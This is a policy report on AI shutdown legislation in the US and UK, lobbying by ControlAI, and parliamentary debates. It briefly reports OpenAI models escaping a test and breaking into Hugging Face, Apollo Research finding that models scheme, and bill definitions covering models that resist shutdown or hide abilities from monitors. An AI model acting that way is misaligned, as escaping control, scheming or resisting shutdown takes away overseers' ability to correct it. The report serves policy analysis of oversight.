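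The bill would cover AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that used its models only internally would be exempt, although those models could also escape. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions every year and, unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, could make them stricter.

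Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company first slowed the model, disabled a dangerous feature or moved customers to an older version. A sudden shutdown could disrupt hospitals or power companies that depended on the model.

The bill does not specify how a developer could switch off copies of a model that other people had downloaded. SB 1047 excluded such copies. Under this bill, the Secretary would have to settle the question by regulation, and a strict rule might make it impossible to publish the weights of a covered model.

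The government could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- interference by a model with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by a model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
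- loss of control, meaning that a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these require no injury, so the Secretary could act on a warning sign. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act earlier, on evidence of risk alone, but only if the potential harm was catastrophic.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then order a response proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and government inspectors would then check. The company could ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while it waited. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also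 go directly to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, five times as long as under the FRONTIER Act. More importantly, the bill excludes events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The exclusion makes sense for most experiments, since companies deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it. But OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when they left the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode arose from a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face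 break-in, which supporters used to promote the bill.

The Kill Switch Act would not override any state safety law, so it avoids one of the main objections to the FRONTIER Act. But if Congress passed both bills as written, the FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause could prevent the Secretary of Homeland Security from shutting down a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

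## July 2024 to August 2026: Britain's promised AI bill does not appear

The Labour Party won the general election of July 4, 2024. Its manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" but did not say what the rules would contain. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had been more specific in opposition. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* (2024). He also wanted to put the AI Safety Institute on "a statutory footing" and make frontier laboratories release their safety data, Transformer reported. Such a law could have ended the reliance on voluntary testing that worried the Commons science committee in May.

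The King's Speech on July 17 included more than 35 bills, on subjects from housing to cyber security, but none specifically on AI, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). The King said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Euronews (2024) noted that many people had expected a bill. Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or the background notes about what a bill was likely to contain. The wording kept the manifesto's narrow focus on developers of the most powerful models but committed ministers only to look for a suitable law. Labour's very large Commons majority gave them the votes to pass one.

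### Two years of postponement

In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to submit large models to the institute for testing. Ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas but did not now expect it before the summer. The sources linked the delay to Donald Trump's return to office. Also in February, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration at an AI summit in Paris, although Downing Street denied that it was following the US lead.

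In January, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had already launched a plan to expand the AI industry and said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. In 2023, Rishi Sunak had given much the same reason for not legislating, so Starmer was returning the government to a position that Labour's manifesto had promised to abandon.

In June 2025 The Guardian reported that the bill would be delayed by at least another year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill in the next session, covering both safety and copyright. Copyright was much harder, because musicians and authors were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle at the technology department in a reshuffle that September.

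By early 2026 ministers had stopped giving dates. On February 3 Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" and "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, announced 37 bills and mentioned no plans for further AI regulation, including on copyright, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One bill would allow regulatory "sandboxes," in which regulators temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses can test new products, including AI. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms of particular sectors. The previous session had lasted 22 months, almost twice the usual length, so a lack of parliamentary time does not explain the missing bill very well.

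Starmer was in serious political trouble when the King read the speech, as Jones (2026) observed in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, and by September Andy Burnham had replaced him. Burnham inherited the manifesto, the majority and the list of bills from May. He could have added an AI bill to that list, but none had appeared by the end of August. Ritchie (2026) urged him to keep the 2024 promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie conceded that the original case had relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities, because the best systems of 2024 could barely search the web independently, but argued that models had since become powerful enough to justify rules of their own.

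### Testing the reasons for delay

Ministers argued most often that regulation would discourage AI companies from coming to Britain. But the manifesto's rules would have applied to a handful of developers, and most businesses that use AI would have had no new duties. Since January 2026 California's SB 53 has also required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so a similar British law would have added little to their costs. Ministers had more reason to worry about compulsory testing before release, because a company might respond by launching its models late in Britain, a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union.

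The government was willing to regulate technology companies in other ways despite its concern for growth. In June 2026 it announced a ban on social media for children under 16, which affects some of the same American firms. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a Labour peer questioned the economic argument in the Lords on January 26. He suggested that companies may hold back if they expect stricter rules but don't know what these will be, and he pointed out that some AI developers had asked for tighter controls. His point about uncertainty is plausible for investors, but developers who ask for regulation in general often oppose particular bills, as OpenAI did in California.

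Britain's wish to stay aligned with Washington better explains the delay in 2025. The Trump administration was hostile to foreign regulation of American technology companies, and Britain wanted a trade deal and investment. But this reason for delay became much weaker in June 2026, when the administration began reviewing frontier models and used export controls against Anthropic. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records the Labour MP Melanie Ward telling the Commons on June 16 that even a government not known for heavy regulation had cut off foreign access to two models for reasons of national security. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the same decision as a warning against relying on American suppliers, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Britain's caution about regulation had not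 protected its access to the models. These events came a month after the King's Speech, too late to change its contents.

The wish for a wider bill is the least convincing reason. Combining safety with copyright could have made sense if ministers had then introduced the combined bill, but the session for which Kyle had promised it began in May 2026 with neither that bill nor the narrow one it was meant to replace.

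Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister in the Lords, offered another argument on January 26, when she said that existing regulators already cover most AI systems. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her examples of data protection guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office and a sandbox for AI medical devices run by the medicines regulator. These bodies can deal with a faulty diagnostic tool or a misuse of personal data, but neither can require a company to test whether a general-purpose model would help someone make a pathogen or would resist being shut down. Labour had promised binding rules because the existing system did not cover such risks.

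### The ministers' meetings

Supporters of regulation suspected that industry had better access to ministers. lgonza (2026) and a co-author tried to measure this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, using ministers' disclosed meetings and the official register of consultant lobbyists. They counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings across all departments from the last quarter of 2024 through the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, while all non-industry voices together had 28.

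Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, an organization that campaigns against superintelligence. Some ControlAI staff helped found the group, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclosed this conflict of interest, and their post argues that ControlAI deserves more funding. The underlying meeting disclosures are official, but deciding which meetings concerned AI and which participants counted as industry required judgment. The published numbers also leave about 40 of the 314 meetings unexplained, because 28 non-industry meetings at a ratio of 8.7 to 1 would imply about 244 with industry.

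The disclosures omit conversations with special advisers and informal contacts, so 530 is a lower bound. Ministers also meet companies as part of their job, and the count does not separate lobbying against a bill from, for example, a meeting with Google about a data center or a skills program. Nor does it compare the department with others. Health ministers probably meet many drug companies too, yet Britain regulates medicines strictly. The figures begin after the first King's Speech left out the bill. They are good evidence that ministers heard far more from companies than from critics while postponing the bill, but they cannot show that the meetings caused the delay.

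### Two debates in the Lords

With no government bill to amend, peers used short debates, which end without a vote, to make ministers state a position.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on January 8, 2026, by asking how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He quoted Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, who had warned of future risks from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control." McCallum's warning was useful to Fairfax because McCallum had no AI product to sell and had not campaigned on the subject. In his speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He quoted the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories had called extinction risk *a* global priority, and said he thought it should be *the*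 global priority. Lord Goldsmith, also a Conservative, said it would be "mad" to ignore a danger that many of the people who built the technology were warning about.

Three weeks later, on January 29, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked whether the government would take a more definite step and propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that holding two debates within a month showed how much concern was growing. Good organization also played a part, as Foster, Hunt and Fairfax all thanked ControlAI for its support. The blogger Lovkush (2026), in *A pause on superintelligent AI*, was impressed by how well prepared the peers were and thought that people who dismissed such concerns would soon be on the fringe. The debate suggests that some peers had thought seriously about the risk, but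 it is weaker evidence that most of the House agreed with them.

Baroness Lloyd replied that AI had to remain "secure and controllable" but did not accept Hunt's proposed moratorium. According to the Church Times, she said that Britain's ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all." In *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, Hersey (2026) also interpreted this strategy as her reason for dismissing the proposal.

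Her argument has some merit. A country with its own researchers can test models and has more influence when others write the rules, as the AI Security Institute's work has shown. But leadership does not answer Hunt's question. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a British one would be as dangerous as any other, and a successful British AI industry would not stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building one. The more direct objection to a moratorium is that other countries might refuse to join or might cheat, leaving behind those that complied.

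One speaker on January 29 recalled Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, whose work on human embryology helped set an international standard, and said the committee had settled the moral question before the technology was available. This is wrong for in vitro fertilization, because the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, four years before the committee was set up. The comparison works better for embryo research, because the committee recommended a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory decades before scientists could keep one alive that long. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990, so there is a British precedent for forbidding something that nobody can yet do. But regulators could enforce the limit by inspecting licensed clinics and laboratories in one country, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work everywhere.

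### NC12: a last-resort power to shut down AI

The only suitable government bill for MPs to amend was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the rules that protect essential services from hackers and extend them to data centers. On March 18, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP from Leeds, tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which ControlAI had helped to draft. Seven Labour MPs co-sponsored it, including John McDonnell, a former shadow chancellor, and Dawn Butler. The other four co-sponsors were the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Sir Desmond Swayne; Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru; and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

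UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) says that regulations "may" give the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that a data center uses or deploys. The clause would not itself have created this power, so a minister who did not want it could have declined to write the regulations.

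If ministers had written them, the Secretary of State could have ordered a shutdown with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised the security or operation of relevant computer networks;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk," meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

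The clause covered criminals or foreign agents who used AI to attack a power grid, as well as an AI system that attacked one by itself. Its definition of catastrophe was broader than California's, because a long national power cut could have qualified even if nobody died.

Data center operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, maintain a secure line to the Secretary of State and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to comply would have been a criminal offense. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The Secretary of State would have had seven days to explain the order to Parliament, and each House would have debated it as soon as practicable.

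Sobel told the Commons that any operator who received a shutdown order could immediately go to the High Court, which could cancel it or award compensation. The bill is less clear, because it gives operators that right under separate powers to enforce the rules on preparation and does not mention it for shutdown orders. An operator could probably still have sought ordinary judicial review, but Parliament would have needed to correct the drafting to provide the safeguard Sobel described.

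A more important limitation was that the amendment did not cover unreleased models. The AI system responsible for the emergency had to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped during internal testing, as an unreleased OpenAI model did that July, would have fallen outside the definition. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. As written, it would not have helped until the system was in use and had compromised a network. The power also did not extend abroad, so the government could not have used it to shut down a model running in an American data center.

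NC12 would also have required the government to report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies. One required topic was the development of systems that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability, including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'." This wording is closer to a description of a report topic than a legal definition, and no prohibition or penalty depended on it, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presented it as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence.

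### What became of NC12

The Commons debated NC12 on June 16, along with many other proposed changes to the bill. Sobel compared NC12 with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which gives ministers emergency powers, and argued that the cost would be small because it would fall on a handful of data centers. Ward supported him, saying that people must be able to switch such systems off "but currently we cannot."

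Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, said the bill already dealt with the problem. It would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organizations if a compromise of their systems, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security. He said a direction could require an organization to stop using an AI model and isolate it. In one respect this power is wider than NC12, because a threat is enough to trigger it and the harm need not be catastrophic. But ordering a hospital or an energy company to stop using a model would leave the model running for everyone else. Data centers would be regulated organizations too, so a minister might be able to direct them, though Narayan did not say that a direction could shut one down. He also offered no equivalent to Sobel's compulsory equipment and emergency exercises, without which an operator might not know how to carry out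 a lawful order quickly.

Sobel did not push the clause to a vote. He asked Narayan for a meeting with him and Ward, and Narayan agreed. Sobel's decision was understandable, since the government easily defeated the three amendments that MPs did vote on, the closest by 246 to 162. Minutes after the debate, Sobel and five of his seven Labour co-sponsors voted with the government against a Liberal Democrat proposal for a strategy on digital sovereignty. They may have opposed that proposal on its merits, but few of them seem to have wanted a confrontation with their own ministers that afternoon. Without a vote, there is no way to know how many MPs would have supported a shutdown power.

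The bill then passed its third reading without a vote, according to Vaz's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and went to the Lords. There Baroness Kidron, who had led the peers' campaign on copyright, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to add AI products and services to the digital services the bill covers. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists it as a probing amendment, which members use to make a minister explain what a bill means. The two peers wanted to know whether the bill applied to generative AI models.

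## November 2024 to mid-2026: briefing politicians one at a time on extinction risk

The peers who opened the two Lords debates in January 2026, and the MP who tabled NC12 that March, had help from ControlAI. Andrea Miotti founded the nonprofit in October 2023, and it first ran short campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. It mainly asks politicians for private meetings, explains the danger and then asks them to say something in public. ControlAI has published a good deal about this method, but nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or its allies.

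### From a cold email to an amendment

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, described her first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. At first she approached members who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she also emailed members with no known interest. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to people who did not answer, because a busy politician may reply only if a message is near the top of the inbox at the right moment. She said nobody got angry with her and some people thanked her.

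A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens by handing over the 2023 extinction statement with its list of signatories. If she began with her own claim that AI could kill everyone, the listener would ask her to prove it, and an adviser from a small campaign group has little authority on the subject. She explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. By then the politician usually wants to know what worries these people. Some object that company heads exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors. She replies that independent scientists say the same, and that some employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak out.

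She waits until then to explain that developers train these systems instead of programming them, and cannot easily tell why they behave as they do. She sums this up as "AI is grown, not built," a phrase politicians can repeat to colleagues and constituents. She then gives an example, such as experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, which found that leading models could scheme to reach a goal. She also brings newspaper articles and polls to show that voters care. In a YouGov survey for ControlAI, 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

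At the end of the meeting, ControlAI asks the politician to sign its campaign statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. It hopes that signatories will later write an article, speak in a debate or propose an amendment. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez wrote in a second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, that she now raises possible actions earlier. ControlAI also worked with parliamentary lawyers on a complete draft bill for any MP or peer willing to introduce it. Alex Sobel later introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons.

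### What the signatories agreed to

Signatories to ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They welcome specialized AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

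When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and their staff, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, although the text is easier to sign than it looks. Signatories repeat what experts have said about extinction and don't have to estimate the danger themselves. Their own claim is about security, and they ask for a law that Labour had already promised. A Labour MP could therefore sign without departing from the party's manifesto, and an opposition member could sign to remind ministers that they had not kept their promise.

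The statement includes neither a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's main goal, nor the licensing system that García Martínez outlined in 2025. That system would have required developers to have a license to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A signature is good evidence that a politician wants a law on powerful AI and does not mind appearing next to a warning of extinction, but poor evidence that they would vote for a ban.

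The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defense secretary. Some had taken up the subject before ControlAI began its briefings. Lord Fairfax had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Lord Clement-Jones had worked on AI policy for years. ControlAI probably did not change their minds, but it gave them something to join.

### What the briefers found

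By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians and held eight meetings with staff alone. She estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that most of these had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but almost nobody on these teams had time to study AI. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none.

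She met basic misunderstandings. Some people assumed that if a model deceived its users, an engineer must have programmed it to do so. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

She had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians to feel different, but they mostly did not. It mattered more whether someone had studied computer science, worked on related legislation or taken an interest in problems that require cooperation, such as environmental ones. This fits the list of signatories, which runs from the Greens to the right of the Conservative Party. It probably helped that the Conservatives had founded the AI Safety Institute and Labour had promised to strengthen it, so neither party had to contradict its record. But she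 met only politicians who agreed to see her, so her meetings would not show whether those who find the subject absurd and decline mostly belong to one party.

Her advice to quote scientists and company heads also rests on experience, since she did not report trying different openings on comparable groups of politicians. It is plausible, because listeners who cannot judge a technical claim can still judge who is making it. But the method depends on a document that is getting old. In April 2026 ControlAI's leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, complained that few experts repeat the warning in public. To a politician, they wrote, an expert who has signed one statement and then gone quiet sounds "weak and almost fake." ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

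### Following the numbers

By late May 2025, one in three parliamentarians briefed by ControlAI had signed. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 112 early in 2026. On May 5, 2026, it stood at 125, according to lgonza and a co-author, both allies of ControlAI. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed afterward.

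The organization calls its method a funnel, a term from sales for the way numbers shrink between a first contact and a purchase. The figures for spring 2026 show how much they shrink:

1. **Invitation.** ControlAI (2026) says it began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. There are roughly 1,700 of them, including peers and members of the devolved legislatures.
2. **Meeting.** ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Even if each was with a different person, only about one lawmaker in ten had attended.
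3. **Signature.** If all 160 meetings had been with people who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures.
4. **Public declaration.** ControlAI had counted 21 occasions on which a lawmaker it had briefed spoke or wrote publicly about AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. That is about one for every six signatories, and the same person could have accounted for more than one.
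5. **Parliamentary action.** Two Lords debates and one amendment had followed, and the Commons later debated the amendment without voting on it.

The third step leaves about 47 of the 125 signatures unexplained. The 48.5% figure excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting started. ControlAI attributes between five and ten signatures to emails from constituents, who had sent more than 10,000 through its website. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues. The briefings started this process, but more than a third of the signatures probably did not come directly from a briefing.

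She also wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster," but new signatures had slowed. ControlAI added roughly 11 supporters a month between May and December 2025, then about five a month over the next five months. In August 2026 its home page still gave the total as "over 125." The most willing politicians may have signed first, and staff may have turned to speeches and amendments. Still, the slowdown suggests that continuing the campaign will not by itself persuade a majority of MPs to sign.

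### What it means to brief a congressional office

ControlAI began regular work in Washington in mid-2025 with roughly one member of staff. By the spring of 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices. Briefing an office normally means meeting an aide who covers technology among several other subjects and decides whether the member hears about it. ControlAI had spoken to about 3% of members and, if each of the 90 offices belonged to a different member, reached the offices of about a sixth of Congress. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's first 140 briefings were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone.

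Miotti and colleagues say the American work took five months, while lgonza says it took about nine. ControlAI reports that constituents have sent more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. It lists no American equivalent of the British statement with members' names on it.

With a budget of $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues say they would hire about 18 people to brief Congress and could meet every member within three to six months. Even at the faster pace of 18 members per adviser in five months, 18 advisers would need about eight months to meet all 535, and the last members to accept would presumably be the least interested. The three leaders put the chance that such a budget would lead to an international ban on superintelligence at about 10%, which they say is mostly gut feeling.

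### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months was impressive. Their disclosed ties to ControlAI matter more here than in their count of ministers' meetings, because here they are judging ControlAI itself.

| Campaign | Support won | Time | Staff working on lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
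| ControlAI (2024) | 125 parliamentarians signed a statement | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (2020), climate and nature | 246 parliamentarians backed a bill | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (2011), EU referendum | 87 MPs signed | About 12 months | 3 to 5 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Over 130 members at its peak | 15 years | 3 to 5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022), against climate policies | About 50 signed open letters | About 3 years | 0.5 to 2, informal |
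| Palestine Solidarity Campaign (2025) | 1,152 local councillors signed a pledge | About 2 months | 1 to 3 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote (2023) | 223,737 voters made a pledge | About 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK (1986), overseas development | Over 375 joined parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6 to 8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005), climate law | 412 MPs signed a motion | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

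Two of the eight did not count parliamentarians, and the others asked for very different things. The closest comparison is with Zero Hour, another small group that asked politicians to back a specific position in public. It gained about 45 supporters a year, compared with about 94 for ControlAI.

That rate depends on the start date. lgonza counted from December 2024, which puts ControlAI slightly ahead of the People's Pledge at 87 a year. But García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, and counting from then lowers the rate to about 75 a year, which is still fast but below that of the People's Pledge.

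The claim that briefings use staff more efficiently than grassroots campaigning is weaker. ControlAI won about 31 supporters a year for each person working on Parliament. By the paper's figures, Zero Hour won between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had one or two such staff. Zero Hour also relied on volunteers and 75,000 registered supporters, but ControlAI had up to a dozen other employees, who produced the publicity and the email tool.

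According to the paper, ControlAI had none of the six advantages that helped the other campaigns, such as founders with political connections or a public already interested in the issue. Extinction was a stranger subject than Europe or the climate, but the campaign could ask the governing party to keep an existing promise and show politicians a statement signed by the heads of the AI companies. The paper also identifies Ted Lieu as the only sitting legislator anywhere who had publicly acknowledged extinction risk before ControlAI started, but Lord Fairfax had done so too.

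Campaigns also lose signatories when politicians leave office. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May 2026 count, so some of ControlAI's 32 signatories in devolved legislatures may no longer hold a seat.

Collecting signatures quickly does not necessarily bring a law closer. Signing the motion for the Big Ask, a climate campaign, committed an MP to very little, because the Commons almost never debates motions of that type. But 412 MPs signed, nearly two-thirds of the House, and around 200,000 people wrote to their representatives. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008. At almost the same stage of ControlAI's campaign, in May 2026, the King's Speech contained no AI bill, and about 7% of MPs had signed ControlAI's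 statement. Most of the statement's signatories were backbenchers and peers, who cannot put a bill in the government's program, while companies had most of the meetings with ministers. The paper acknowledges that its evidence cannot show how many signatories would have reached the same view without a briefing.

### Other efforts in Washington

The Center for AI Policy had tried to reach Congress earlier. At its launch in 2023 it promised to be "explicit about extinction risk with policy makers." It grew from four volunteers with no political experience to ten staff by January 2025. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, often returning to the same people every quarter, and hosted 20 events. At one in February 2025, student teams demonstrated AI risks to staffers, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, stayed for half an hour.

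The center also wrote a complete model bill, published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Under the bill, private auditors would have examined the most advanced models, and a small government office could have blocked a release if the audit was inadequate. Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed. The edits influenced legislation more directly than a signature on a statement would, but the center has not named the offices, so outsiders cannot verify the edits.

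The center, which had been meeting many of Congress's AI staffers every few months, ran out of money and closed in 2025. Former staff admit that it hired too quickly and that two early team members left after disagreements about direction. They also fault donors for spending far more on AI safety research than on lobbying. Donors have reasons for caution, since clumsy lobbying can make an issue partisan or produce a bad law that Congress never repeals. American tax rules also discourage gifts to groups that mainly lobby, because donors cannot deduct them.

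Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network testified to the House China committee, and the group has also lobbied Congress since early 2024. PauseAI US, which organizes volunteers and wants a treaty against superintelligence, reported more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. Stanford University takes a more academic approach, with a three-day course for congressional staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Fei-Fei Li, who opposed California's SB 1047, as a convener.

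AI companies also brief lawmakers. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic met the House Homeland Security Committee about models with advanced hacking abilities. A week earlier, the committee had heard about "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards users have bypassed. Its chair, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, told Axios that such meetings help ensure "Congress is asking the right questions." He was talking about cyber defense and competition with China, subjects on which the companies have useful knowledge and largely share the committee's interests. The companies also have many more people in Washington. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many of them would have worked on subjects other than AI.

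### Does talk of extinction cost credibility?

Many people who work on AI policy have avoided the word "extinction" with politicians, fearing it would make them sound like cranks. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, attacked this habit in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Experts had told him extinction lay outside the "Overton window," the range of ideas that politicians treat as respectable, and advised him to discuss current problems instead. He replied that 112 British lawmakers had now signed. In his view, politicians need little persuading that extinction would be bad, and most have never heard that experts fear it.

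The British signatures disprove the strongest form of the experts' warning, that no politician would sign anything that mentioned extinction. But the word may still have put some politicians off. A politician who thinks a campaigner is a crank will usually ignore the next email, and ControlAI's figures don't count such people.

A reader who commented on Alfour's post questioned how much the signatures meant. The reader counted only 35 MPs among the 112 and looked up five of them. One, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing on AI or only material on subjects such as deepfakes and the energy use of data centers. An unrelated motion on the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs, so signing something critical of AI was not unusual. Five is a tiny sample, but ControlAI's count of 21 public declarations is consistent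 with it. Alfour replied that his article was meant to show that the experts' prediction had failed, and that he wants politicians to take a series of public steps, each harder than the last. That plan is sensible, but it should be judged by the later steps, which few signatories have taken.

Lake's speech relied on Apollo Research's experiments. Alfour had criticized model-testing organizations for avoiding the subject of extinction, but ControlAI's briefers use their results. Campaigners probably need test results as well as warnings of extinction, because without the results a politician has only the word of famous people.

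Another commenter accused ControlAI of having exaggerated the harm from deepfakes, in its earlier campaign, in order to slow AI down. Alfour denied it, and Miotti and colleagues call that campaign sincere. Still, campaigners who say openly that extinction is their main worry are harder to accuse of hiding it.

The Center for AI Policy's experience suggests that politicians may object less to the warning than to the proposed remedy. Its staff spoke openly about catastrophic risk, but when they raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, congressional aides gave them blank stares and soon ended the meeting. When they proposed compulsory audits, aides invited them back. ControlAI's British statement also pairs a frightening warning with a moderate request. In the United States, ControlAI asks for a global ban and has had no trouble getting meetings, but it has not reported how many members agreed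 with the request.

Some critics think campaigners should open with a subject other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes more than 800 community groups in 49 states that are organizing against data centers. Working with these groups would bring campaigners the support of far more voters, and a similarly mixed coalition defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. ControlAI has chosen not to work with them. It says it does not support moratoriums on data centers, because they do not deal with extinction. Its leaders argue that people who only dislike AI in general would settle for half-measures. They are probably right that opponents of a local data center would not insist on a treaty about superintelligence, but a campaign that accepts only supporters who share its main fear will stay small for longer.

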